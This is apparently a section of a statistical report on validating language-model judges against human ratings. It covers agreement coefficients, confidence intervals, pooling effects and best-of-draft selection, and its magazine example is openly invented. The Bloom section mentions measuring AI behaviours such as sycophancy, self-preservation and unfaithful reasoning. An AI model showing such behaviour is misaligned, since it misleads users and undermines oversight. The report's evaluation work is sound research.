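The third finding is a shift in level. Averaged over the 11 dimensions, the judge scored human-written stories 1.3 points higher than the raters did, and AI stories 1.6 points higher. The judge was more lenient towards both, and only the difference between these two figures reflects extra leniency towards AI text. On average, the raters scored AI stories 0.14 points above human-written ones, and the judge scored them 0.40 points above.

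The preferences for overall creativity were almost equal, at 0.11 points for the raters and 0.10 for the judge. Only the judge's gap was statistically significant, because its scores varied much less. But scores were capped at 5, so the judge's true preference for the AI stories may be stronger than its scores show. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so a general preference for AI-written prose would fit the data better.

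Having few raters per story could explain the weak ordering but not the shift in level. The noise in their ratings mostly averages out over 100 stories, leaving a standard error of about 0.09 points.

### Lin's coefficient for the story judge

The published averages are enough for a rough calculation of Lin's coefficient on the human-written stories. The standard deviations below are the study's standard errors multiplied by 10, the square root of the number of stories. Pearson's *r* was not published, so it is estimated here from τ-b with the formula for normal data, which is only approximate with so many ties.

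| | Elaboration | Creativity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' mean (standard deviation) | 3.17 (0.9) | 3.16 (0.9) | 3.20 (0.9) |
| Judge's mean (standard deviation) | 4.86 (0.4) | 4.90 (0.4) | 4.77 (0.6) |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Mean difference | 1.69 | 1.74 | 1.57 |
| *r*, estimated from τ-b | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
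| Lin's coefficient if *r* were 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

For elaboration, the calculation is 2 × 0.47 × 0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.16 + 0.81 + 1.69²), or 0.09. The bottom row does not depend on an estimate of *r*. Even if the judge's scores had been perfectly linearly related to the raters', their level and spread would have kept the coefficient at 0.30 or below.

Some of these faults are easier to repair than others. Subtracting 1.69 points from every elaboration score would raise Lin's coefficient from 0.09 to 0.35, and stretching the scores to match the raters' spread would raise it to 0.47. Raising it further would require a better ordering. Neither adjustment would help for surprise, because there is almost no correlation to recover. No adjustment can separate 100 AI stories that all have a score of 5. Lin's coefficient for them is 0, and the mean absolute error for creativity is 1.73 points.

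*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the opposite case. It compared GPT-4o's ratings of science-fiction stories by a small Llama model with the average ratings of nine students. On each of five qualities, the mean difference was at most 0.018 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The ICC was between 0.58 and 0.65, and Pearson's *r* was between 0.61 and 0.69.

The study also reports Bland-Altman limits of agreement. Bland and Altman's *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* called the use of correlation to assess agreement misleading. The limits are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and they cover about 95% of items if the differences are normally distributed. For the stories' scientific concepts, the limits were −0.32 and 0.35.

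Much of this apparent precision came from stories that hardly differed in their human scores. The human averages had a standard deviation of only 0.23, so a judge that gave every story the overall human average would have had limits of agreement of about −0.45 and 0.45. GPT-4o did get the level right, and its ordering was moderately good.

### Variation between runs of the same judge

A language model judge can give the same story a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, because its output is usually partly random. To measure this, researchers have the judge score each item several times and calculate its dependability, which is the reliability of its scores with repeated runs taking the place of raters.

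For example, if the variance is 0.50 between items and 0.10 between runs, dependability is 0.83 (0.50 ÷ 0.60) for one run and 0.94 for the average of three.

High dependability means only that the judge would give similar scores again. Suppose a judge scores 0.8 points too high on average, and its runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical (root-mean-square) error of a single run is √(0.64 + 0.25), or 0.94 points. Averaging ten runs lowers it to 0.82, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.80.

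Sunkavalli found this pattern in the essay scores. One or two runs were enough for a dependability of 0.80, but averaging more did not bring the models up to human accuracy, and on three of four sets of English essays they still did worse than a second trained human rater. Model updates caused more instability than repeated runs. In all five comparisons of an older and a newer version, the level of the scores shifted, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point scale. A school that switched versions between two years could mistake the shift for a change in its students' writing.

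Repeated runs also provide a baseline for comparing judges. If two judges' ratings differ no more often than one judge's ratings differ between runs, there is little point in asking which judge is better. Rao and Callison-Burch sent 106 submissions to their judges a second time to get this baseline.

### Whether the grading scale matters

Tutone and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, while other researchers use 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of scale affects agreement between human and model scores. They took 25 items from each of six datasets, covering summaries, chatbot answers, truthfulness, moral choices, toxicity and similarity of meaning. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored all 150 items on three scales. The students used the scales in separate sessions, about a week or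 more apart. The researchers compared the students' average with the models' average for each item.

| Scale | ICC, absolute agreement | Mean absolute error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but its ICC was only 0.013 higher than on the 0–100 scale, which is too small a lead to support a general rule. The researchers repeated the test with two of the models, Llama and Gemini, at four randomness settings. The 0–5 scale was best or within 0.006 of the best each time. However, changing the setting alone moved Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale between 0.704 and 0.784, a much larger difference than the one between the two scales. The best scale also varied by dataset, and was 0–100 for similarity of meaning and 0–10 for chatbot answers.

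The result does not necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that finer scales slightly raise correlations. Li, Zhao and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. They therefore tested the range of numbers, not how many different scores were available. Differences in level also lower the ICC but do not affect a correlation.

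The ICC and Lin's coefficient depend on the range of quality, as ordinary correlations do. On the 0–5 scale, the models' average error was smaller for chatbot answers (8.5% of the scale) than for similarity of meaning (10.2%). Yet the ICC was only 0.517 for chatbot answers, compared with 0.905 for similarity of meaning, as one would expect if the chatbot answers differed much less in quality. Mixing six kinds of items also raises the overall ICC, which was 0.853 even though three of the six datasets had an ICC below 0.6.

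The numbers used on a rating scale can also affect the correlation. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had models rate the coherence of SummEval's summaries on four versions of a five-point scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, Spearman's correlation with the human ratings was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4, 0.31 from 1 to 5, 0.26 from 2 to 6 and 0.43 from 3 to 7. On the 2–6 scale, the model gave a large share of the summaries a 4. For Qwen2.5 14B, the correlation was highest from 1 to 5, at 0.47, and lowest from 2 to 6, at 0.31. These are small models, and results for larger ones may vary less between scales, but a team that changes the scale after validating a judge should validate it again.

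## Small samples, pooled data and per-category breakdowns

Every coefficient in a validation study comes from one sample of items, and another sample would have given a different value. The difference is usually small with 1,600 summaries, but with 40 items it can be large enough to change the conclusion about an automated judge.

### A confidence interval for ρ

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the correlation for all items of that kind. The range should not be symmetrical when the correlation is high. If the true value is 0.90, a small sample can give 0.75 but can't give 1.05. In 1915 the statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by stretching the scale:

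*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *ρ*) ÷ (1 − *ρ*))

On the stretched scale, chance errors are roughly normal. For Pearson's coefficient and normally distributed data, *z* has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3), as *Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) explains. Spearman's coefficient varies a little more, so a common approximation by Bonett and Wright widens the error:

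*standard error* = √((1 + *ρ*²/2) ÷ (*n* − 3))

The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below *z* to 1.96 above it, and the formula *ρ* = (e²ᶻ − 1) ÷ (e²ᶻ + 1) converts both ends back to values of *ρ*. For a *ρ* of 0.50 on 50 items, *z* is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.155. The ends are 0.246 and 0.853, which convert to 0.24 and 0.69. The table gives more intervals calculated the same way.

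| Observed ρ | 20 items | 50 items | 100 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.17 to 0.66 | 0.02 to 0.54 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.78 | 0.24 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.42 to 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

The formula is only a rough guide for quality ratings. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) notes that Fisher's method assumes normally distributed scores, but neither the metric scores nor the human ratings in the paper's data were normally distributed. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) cites earlier work showing that such approximations can be inaccurate, and derives intervals that allow for ties.

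The approximation does well in one of their examples, which uses counts of two plant species in 100 plots of rainforest in Trinidad and has many ties. Spearman's ρ, computed on average ranks, is 0.222, and their 90% interval is 0.056 to 0.376. The approximation, with 1.645 in place of 1.96, gives 0.057 to 0.376.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap avoids assuming any particular distribution. A program draws items at random from the original sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some items appear more than once and others not at all. The program calculates ρ for the new sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

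The bootstrap can fail when nearly all the ratings tie. The constructed judge from earlier in the report gave nine items a 4 and one a 5. About 35% of the bootstrap samples would contain only 4s, so ρ would be undefined for them.

Sixteen summaries of one article are not sixteen independent pieces of evidence, because anything in the article that causes the judge to misrate one summary may affect its ratings of the others. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole articles and keep each article's summaries together. Resampling single summaries would usually make the interval too narrow.

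### "Different from zero" and "strong"

The *p*-value of a correlation is the probability of getting a value at least this far from 0 if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It depends on the sample size as well as the strength of the relation. With 1,600 independent items, a ρ of 0.05 has a *p*-value of about 0.046, which most researchers would call significant. But an automated judge with this result is almost certainly poor, since a ρ of 0.05 means it orders only about 52% of pairs correctly if the scores are normally distributed. With ten items, a ρ of 0.55 is not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.89, so the judge may be excellent or useless.

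The plant counts fall between these cases. The correlation of 0.222 has a *p*-value of 0.027, and Pohle and colleagues describe the tendency of the species to grow together as mild. They also show that when two sets of scores are unrelated, ρ on average ranks varies by about 1 ÷ √*n* in large samples, with or without ties, whereas the variation in Kendall's τ-b depends on ties. Their formula implies that τ-b varies 20% more by chance than it would without ties if both the judge and the raters spread their scores evenly over five values. A test that ignored this would give significant results too easily.

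Very small samples are common when the items being ranked are judges or systems. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compares how six benchmarks rank seven judges on position robustness, which is how well a judge avoids being swayed by the order of the answers. Several pairs of benchmarks have a ρ of 0.71, but with only seven judges, the approximate interval for that value is −0.21 to 0.96. The paper sensibly treats correlations over its seven judges as descriptive and leaves out groups too small for stable rank correlations.

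### Bloom: 40 transcripts and 11 candidate judges

Bloom is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025 for measuring how often an AI model shows a given behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions. One model invents scenarios and plays the user, the model under test responds, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. To check the judge, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75.

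The approximate intervals are 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus and 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet. Even at 0.72, Opus would agree strongly with the labels, ordering about 76% of pairs correctly if the scores were normally distributed. The intervals assume that the 40 transcripts are independent. In the extreme case, the transcripts of each behaviour would count as a single observation, leaving only 12 observations and widening the interval for Opus to 0.48 to 0.97.

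It is less certain that Opus is the better judge. Overlapping intervals don't settle the question, because both models scored the same transcripts and a difficult one may have misled both. The more closely the two judges agree, the stronger the evidence that the gap is real. For Pearson correlations of 0.86 and 0.75, a standard test gives a *p*-value of about 0.08 if the judges' scores correlate at 0.7 and less than 0.01 if they correlate at 0.9. A bootstrap of the difference, using the same resampled transcripts for both judges each time, would test the gap directly.

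The best judge's score also tends to overstate its true quality, since the winner was probably both good and lucky. Suppose all 11 judges had a true ρ of 0.75 and their errors were independent. The best of them would then typically score about 0.85 on 40 transcripts. In practice the judges scored the same transcripts, which makes their errors less independent and the effect smaller. Luck alone also explains Bloom's results poorly, because the runner-up in this example would typically score 0.82, much closer to the winner than Sonnet was to Opus. Opus's 0.86 may still be somewhat high, and scoring new transcripts with Opus alone would remove the effect.

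Gupta and colleagues had repeatedly revised the judge's prompts in response to the two leading models' mistakes, and they name this as a likely reason for those models' good results. The comparison is therefore unfair to the other nine models, which might improve with prompts adapted to them. This matters less to someone who wants to use Opus with Bloom's own prompts, because the study tested that combination. The team labelled the 40 transcripts only after finalising the prompts, which reduces the risk that it had fitted the prompts to the test. But the developers did the labelling themselves, and other people might judge a behaviour such as sycophancy differently.

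Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more, so the judge has to place transcripts correctly above or below that threshold. A rank correlation doesn't test this. Gupta and colleagues therefore sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. In the few cases where one score was low and the other high, the researchers found no systematic error, only causes such as heavy jargon or a borderline behaviour. This comparison is more relevant to Bloom's use than the 0.86 correlation. The weaker agreement in the middle group still matters, because a 6 that should be a 7 changes the main result.

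They also had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models, Sonnet 4 in particular, almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially for unfaithful reasoning and self-preservation, and for transcripts with higher average scores. A second run on the same transcripts could therefore noticeably change GPT-5's single-run correlation, but would hardly change Claude's.

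In a separate test that did not rely on human labels, the team instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours, hid the instructions from the judge, and compared these models with ordinary versions. Bloom separated the two for nine of the behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

Each of the 12 behaviours has only three or four transcripts, too few for separate correlations. The 0.86 correlation is calculated across all the transcripts, so it could reflect differences between behaviours as well as between transcripts of the same behaviour.

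### How pooling can raise or lower a correlation

In this constructed example, a panel and a judge rank four poems and four instruction manuals, with 8 as the best.

| Text | Poem A | Poem B | Poem C | Poem D | Manual A | Manual B | Manual C | Manual D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Judge's rank | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Within the poems alone and within the manuals alone, ρ is exactly 0, but over all eight texts it is 0.76. The pooled value is higher only because the judge and the panel both rate the manuals above the poems.

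For Pearson's coefficient, a formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose two categories have equal numbers of items and the same correlation *r* inside each. The judge's averages for the categories differ by *a* standard deviations and the panel's by *b*, measured with the spread inside a category. Then

*pooled correlation* = (*r* + *ab*/4) ÷ √((1 + *a*²/4)(1 + *b*²/4))

| Constructed case | *r* inside each category | Panel's gap | Judge's gap | Pooled correlation |
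|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rate category 2 higher, no skill inside | 0.00 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Both rate category 2 higher, some skill inside | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Only the panel rates category 2 higher | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Panel rates category 2 higher, judge rates it lower | 0.50 | 2 | −2 | −0.25 |

In the last row, a judge with moderate skill in both categories has a negative pooled correlation. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

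The pooled correlation is useful for choosing between different kinds of text, such as a poem and a manual, because it partly reflects whether the automated judge gives higher scores to the kinds readers prefer. For choosing between four drafts of the same poem, the correlation within the category is the relevant one, since all the drafts are the same kind of text.

### Four ways of grouping the scores

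When several systems respond to the same inputs, researchers can group the scores in four ways, which Gao and colleagues define as follows. The examples use SummEval's 16 systems and 100 articles.

| Grouping | Calculation for SummEval | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| All items (global) | one coefficient over 1,600 summaries | ordering any two summaries |
| Per input | 100 coefficients over 16 summaries each, averaged | ordering summaries of the same article |
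| Per system | 16 coefficients over 100 summaries each, averaged | finding a system's better and worse summaries |
| System averages | one coefficient over 16 averages | ordering the systems |

The four can differ completely. In the next constructed example, three systems each summarised three articles, and each cell gives the panel's score, then the judge's, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 |
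|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1, 3 | 4, 6 | 7, 9 |
| System B | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 |
| System C | 3, 1 | 6, 4 | 9, 7 |

Over all nine summaries, ρ is 0.80. Per system it is 1, because the judge ranks each system's summaries in the same order as the panel. Per input it is −1, because the judge reverses the panel's ranking of the systems on every article, and the system averages also give −1. Reporting only the 0.80 would make this judge look suitable for a leaderboard, where it would put the systems in reverse order.

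On real data, Gao and colleagues found that any two of their 12 measures (four groupings combined with three coefficients) ranked the 32 metrics differently, and that changing the grouping made more difference than changing the coefficient. They then compared how well the measures separate metrics, using the average *p*-value from tests of whether two metrics differ (lower is better), and how consistent the measures' rankings are. To test consistency, they split the inputs in half at random 1,000 times, ranked the metrics on each half, and calculated Kendall's τ between the two rankings. They averaged the results over 30 sets of ratings.

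| Grouping | Average *p*, Pearson | Average *p*, Spearman | Consistency, Pearson | Consistency, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| Per input | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.768 | 0.738 |
| Per system | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.653 | 0.643 |
| System averages | 0.136 | 0.339 | 0.698 | 0.485 |

They summarise this as a ranking from best to worst: all items, per input, per system, and system averages. That order holds for Spearman's coefficient, but with Pearson's, system averages do better than the per-system grouping. Spearman's weak results for system averages are unsurprising, since each dataset has only 5 to 16 systems and swapping the ranks of two can change ρ considerably.

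These tests favour stable and sensitive measures, but such a measure is not necessarily the right one. Pooling all items gives the largest sample, but it also allows differences between inputs to affect the coefficient. A metric that mainly detects which articles are easy could therefore get a very stable score. Gao and colleagues mention a study by Perrella and co-authors, which found that global and system-level grouping may be unfair to some metrics. It is better to choose the grouping that suits the decision the judge will support, and then collect enough items to make the correlation stable.

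Many papers do not state clearly how they group the data, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) states that, unless it specifies otherwise, it calculates accuracy, ρ and τ-b within each query's group of answers and averages the results. Fisher's formula is for a single correlation, so an average like this needs a bootstrap interval computed by resampling whole queries. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* raises the same doubt about applying Fisher's formula to averaged coefficients.

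High correlation on system averages is weak evidence of agreement on single items. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, cite a study of conversational systems in which metrics with a system-level ρ of 1 had agreement on individual labels ranging from 0.12 to 0.61. Averaging over many responses cancels errors in individual ratings. Dietz and colleagues recommend checking both levels, partly because future systems may differ from those tested.

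### Reading a breakdown by category

Many papers also split their results by topic, genre or quality and discuss where the judge is strong or weak. Each category then has fewer items, so its coefficient varies more. If a judge's true ρ is 0.30 everywhere and each category has 20 items, sampling error alone can produce coefficients from about −0.2 to 0.7. With ten such categories, the highest coefficient would typically be about 0.60 and the lowest about −0.07. A reader could easily mistake that gap for a difference in skill between, say, comedy and horror, although the judge is equally good at all ten.

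To compare two categories, one can convert both coefficients to *z* and divide the difference by its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For a ρ of 0.60 in one category and 0.10 in another, with 20 independent items each, the difference in *z* is 0.593 and its standard error is 0.359. The result is 1.65, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true ρ values of 0.30 and 0.50, a study would need about 300 items in each category.

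The threshold should be stricter when someone picks the most extreme of many categories after seeing the results. Printing an interval beside each coefficient helps readers avoid overinterpreting it. Li and colleagues do this in their review of medical judges, charting a 95% interval for each of the 13 studies.

### Speech clips with different kinds of distortion

A real difference between categories may come from the human ratings as well as the judge. Cumlin shows this with DNSMOS Pro, which predicts how people will rate the quality of a speech recording, on 2,500 clips with five ratings each. The first two columns of figures are Cumlin's Pearson correlations and ceilings, and the other two are calculated from them.

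| Clips | Correlation | Ceiling | Corrected for noise | Expected with equal skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 | – |
| Bandpass filtered (some frequencies removed) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Noise in the ratings partly explains the low correlation of 0.39 for bursts, but the corrected value of 0.56 is still far below the 0.92 for all clips. Cumlin concludes that both a better predictor and more reliable ratings would help.

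Another possible explanation for the rest of the drop is that these clips differ less in true quality, which would lower both the ceiling and the correlation. The last column applies the formula for restricted range, assuming that the noise in the ratings and the predictor's scatter are the same in every subset, and its values are close to all three observed correlations. The low correlation for bursts is therefore weak evidence that the program handles them worse than other distortions. The assumption of equal noise may be wrong, since people may disagree more about bursts. Comparing the program's average error in points across the subsets would be a better test of whether it handles bursts worse.

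Cumlin does not give the number of clips in each subset. With 50 clips, the interval for a Pearson correlation of 0.39 would be 0.13 to 0.60, and with 500 it would be 0.32 to 0.46.

### POLLUX: pooling to avoid ties and small samples

*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes POLLUX, a benchmark for language models that write in Russian. Experts scored answers to 2,100 prompts of 35 types, using 66 criteria such as literacy, creativity and rhyme, most of them on a scale of 0, 1 and 2. After filtering, the dataset had 159,632 answer-criterion pairs, each with an average expert score.

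To test automated judges on these data, they calculated Spearman's ρ for each task type and each answering model, pooling all the criteria. They chose not to calculate it by criterion because the three-point scale produces many ties and each criterion has relatively few observations. They also acknowledge that pooling can raise ρ through a "Simpson-type paradox" when the judge's and experts' averages shift together across criteria.

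The concern about sample size applies to some criteria but not to most of the data. The 159,632 observations average about 2,400 for each of the 66 criteria, enough for an interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.34 around a ρ of 0.30 if they are independent. But the counts are uneven, and the published averages for correct units of measurement are consistent with only about 50 answers. Splitting each criterion further by task and model would also leave many small groups. That is a reason to omit those groups or give them wide intervals, but the common criteria could still have had their own coefficients.

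The argument about ties is weaker. In the earlier ten-item example, identical scores gave a ρ of 1 despite the ties, which contradicts Martynov and colleagues' claim that ties lower ρ in small samples even when the judge agrees perfectly with the expert. Ties do limit ρ if the expert averages are finer than the judge's scores. More data doesn't remove ties, because with three possible scores, at least a third of the pairs in a large sample tie. Pooling can reduce the share of ties only by mixing criteria with different typical scores. If every answer gets a 2 for safety and a 0 for initiative, all pairs tie within each criterion, but only half of the pooled pairs do. The newly separated pairs compare one answer's safety with another's initiative, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers.

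The effect could be large here, because the criteria have very different averages. The experts gave an average of 1.99 for avoiding excessive repetition, 1.95 for avoiding generation errors, 0.57 for literacy and 0.09 for initiative. In a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations for 12 criteria that apply to texts of any kind, 67% of the variance in the expert scores would lie between criteria if each occurred equally often. A program that always gave a criterion's average score, without reading the answers, would then have a Pearson correlation of √0.67, or 0.82, with the experts and a Spearman correlation of about 0.78. Leaving out two yes-or-no criteria that are nearly always 0 lowers the Pearson figure to 0.72.

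The best judge in the study, GPT-4o, had a pooled ρ of 0.753. The comparison is only approximate because the 12 criteria are not the whole dataset, but it is close enough to make the 0.753 hard to interpret. Much of GPT-4o's score could come from identifying which criteria almost every answer meets. GPT-4o did not have the experts' averages, and another judge, M-Prometheus-14B, reached only 0.089, so a high pooled value is not automatic.

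The pooled coefficient hides large differences in error between criteria. In the same paper, Martynov and colleagues report that GPT-4o's average error was 1.54 points for literacy, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2, and 0.04 for excessive repetition. They could easily have checked the pooled ρ by including, as a baseline, the program that gives each criterion's average, and by averaging the correlations within the criteria that have enough answers and enough variation.

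Sample size is less of a problem in the breakdown by task. GPT-4o's ρ was 0.86 on explaining concepts (50 prompts) and 0.44 on modifying code (125 prompts). Even if each prompt counted only once, the confidence intervals would be 0.75 to 0.93 and 0.28 to 0.57, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The cause is still unclear. Specialists were in short supply, so only one expert scored each answer on the technical tasks, which probably made those ratings noisier. The tasks also use different criteria, and differences between the criteria's average scores affect each pooled coefficient.

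## What a weakly correlated judge can and cannot be used for

A weak correlation often has several causes at once, and the checks described so far can separate them. Suppose a magazine tests an automated judge on 120 short stories, 30 picked at random from past submissions in each of four genres. A panel of three readers scores every story from 1 to 5. The panel means average 3.10, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The judge gives 30 stories a 3, 78 a 4 and 12 a 5, and its Spearman correlation with the panel means is 0.22. All the figures for this magazine are invented.

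### Diagnosing a correlation of 0.22

The 95% confidence interval for the judge's ρ of 0.22 runs from about 0.04 to 0.39. Sampling error could make a mediocre judge look poor, but a good judge would be unlikely to score this low. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a ρ of 0.22 means that the judge and the panel order about 57% of pairs the same way, and even a ρ of 0.39 would raise that to only 63%.

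Noise in the readers' scores explains more of the low correlation. If one reader's reliability is 0.25, the reliability of the panel mean is 0.50 and the correlation ceiling is 0.71. Correcting the observed 0.22 for this noise gives 0.31, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.55. The judge would then order about 60% of pairs the same way as a very large panel. It is somewhat better than 0.22 suggests, but still far below the ceiling.

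The judge uses only three scores, so it ties 49% of the pairs. With that many ties, ρ could still reach 0.84, so ties can't be the main cause of the low correlation. The magazine runs the judge ten times on each story and averages the scores, which removes most of the ties but raises ρ only to 0.25. When the original scores do separate two stories, the judge is right about 63% of the time. The 57% figure is lower because it includes the tied pairs and gives each a 50% chance of being right.

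The judge's standard deviation is 0.57, or 0.72 of the panel's. With a panel reliability of 0.50, a perfect judge's ratio would be 0.71, so the smaller spread isn't evidence of compression. The judge's average score is 0.75 points too high, which doesn't affect ρ but will matter for thresholds. Even if a narrow range of quality lowered ρ, the result still applies, because the magazine tested the judge on the kind of stories the judge will score.

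By genre, ρ is 0.42 for crime, 0.25 for romance, 0.12 for fantasy and 0.01 for horror. With 30 stories per genre, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.4 between the highest and lowest ρ even if the judge were equally accurate in all four genres, so these figures don't show that it rates crime stories more accurately than horror. The average ρ within genres is 0.20, so differences in average ratings between genres contribute little to the overall 0.22.

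The last check compares the judge with a trivial baseline, word count. Word count correlates at 0.27 with the panel means and the judge at 0.22, so word count ranks the stories at least as well. The judge's scores also correlate at 0.60 with word count. Controlling for length cuts the judge's correlation with the panel to 0.08, or 0.11 after correcting for noise in the readers' ratings. The judge's scores probably contain a real signal, but a word count could provide most of it.

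*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* describes a careful way to run this last check. It compares the raw correlation with the one controlled for length, and uses 5,000 bootstrap samples to put an interval around each correlation and around the difference between them. Without the interval around the difference, a drop from 0.22 to 0.08 could look more certain than it is.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

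A weak judge can still be useful for choosing between drafts. Suppose a writing program produces *n* drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. With four drafts and normally distributed scores, the winner's score is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Quality rises by only *r* standard deviations for each standard deviation of the judge's scores, so

*expected gain* = *r* × expected maximum of *n* normal draws

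| Drafts | Gain with perfect choice | Gain with *r* = 0.6 | Gain with *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

The gains are in standard deviations of quality, relative to picking a draft at random. With *r* = 0.3 and four drafts, the average choice moves from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. That may be worthwhile if producing drafts takes almost no time or money.

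In the formula, *r* is also the share of the possible gain that the judge captures. Noise in the human ratings doesn't change the gain in points, because it lowers the correlation and widens the panel's spread by the same factor. If the magazine's judge ranked drafts of one story as well as it ranks different stories, using it to choose from four drafts would gain about 0.18 points (0.22 × 0.80 × 1.03), while picking the longest draft would gain 0.22.

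That condition is demanding, because only the correlation among candidates for the same prompt matters. In the test by Landesberg described earlier, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, but only 0.27 among the four responses to the same prompt. Most of the variance in the reference scores (81%) lay between prompts, and agreement on those differences doesn't help in choosing a response. Choosing by GPT-5's scores captured 21% of the possible gain, slightly less than the 27% that the formula predicts. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

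Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, fit the formula well:

| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Easy candidates can make a judge look much better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its share of the gain to 67%, though it was no better at separating the good responses. In a pilot where all four responses came from one model, the judge captured only 2% of the gain, despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the 2% figure is very imprecise, but the result matters because most developers choose between drafts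 from a single model.

Landesberg suggests that choosing from four drafts becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is a reasonable rough guide, but the right threshold depends on what the extra drafts cost and how much a small improvement is worth.

### Ranking systems from weak scores

Averaging over many items can let a weak judge rank systems accurately. Suppose System A's stories are better than System B's by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and a judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with quality. The expected difference between the systems' average scores from the judge is then 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 500 stories from each system, the chance error in that difference has a standard deviation of √(2 ÷ 500), or 0.063. The expected difference is 1.42 times that, so the judge ranks A first about 92% of the time.

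Perfect scores would give the same accuracy with 45 stories per system, and single reader ratings with a reliability of 0.25 would take 180. The judge is inefficient, but that may not matter to an editor who can score 500 stories for a few dollars.

This works only if the judge's errors don't favour one of the systems. Suppose the judge also rates B 0.10 standard deviations too high because of B's style. For the magazine's judge, that would be less than 0.06 points on the five-point scale.

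| Stories from each system | A comes first, no favouritism | A comes first, bonus for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 48% |
| 500 | 92% | 44% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 31% |

If a judge's bias toward one system is large enough to reverse the ranking, collecting more ratings makes the wrong ranking look more certain. This is more likely with a weakly correlated judge, because its scores reflect less of the real difference between systems while the bias stays the same size.

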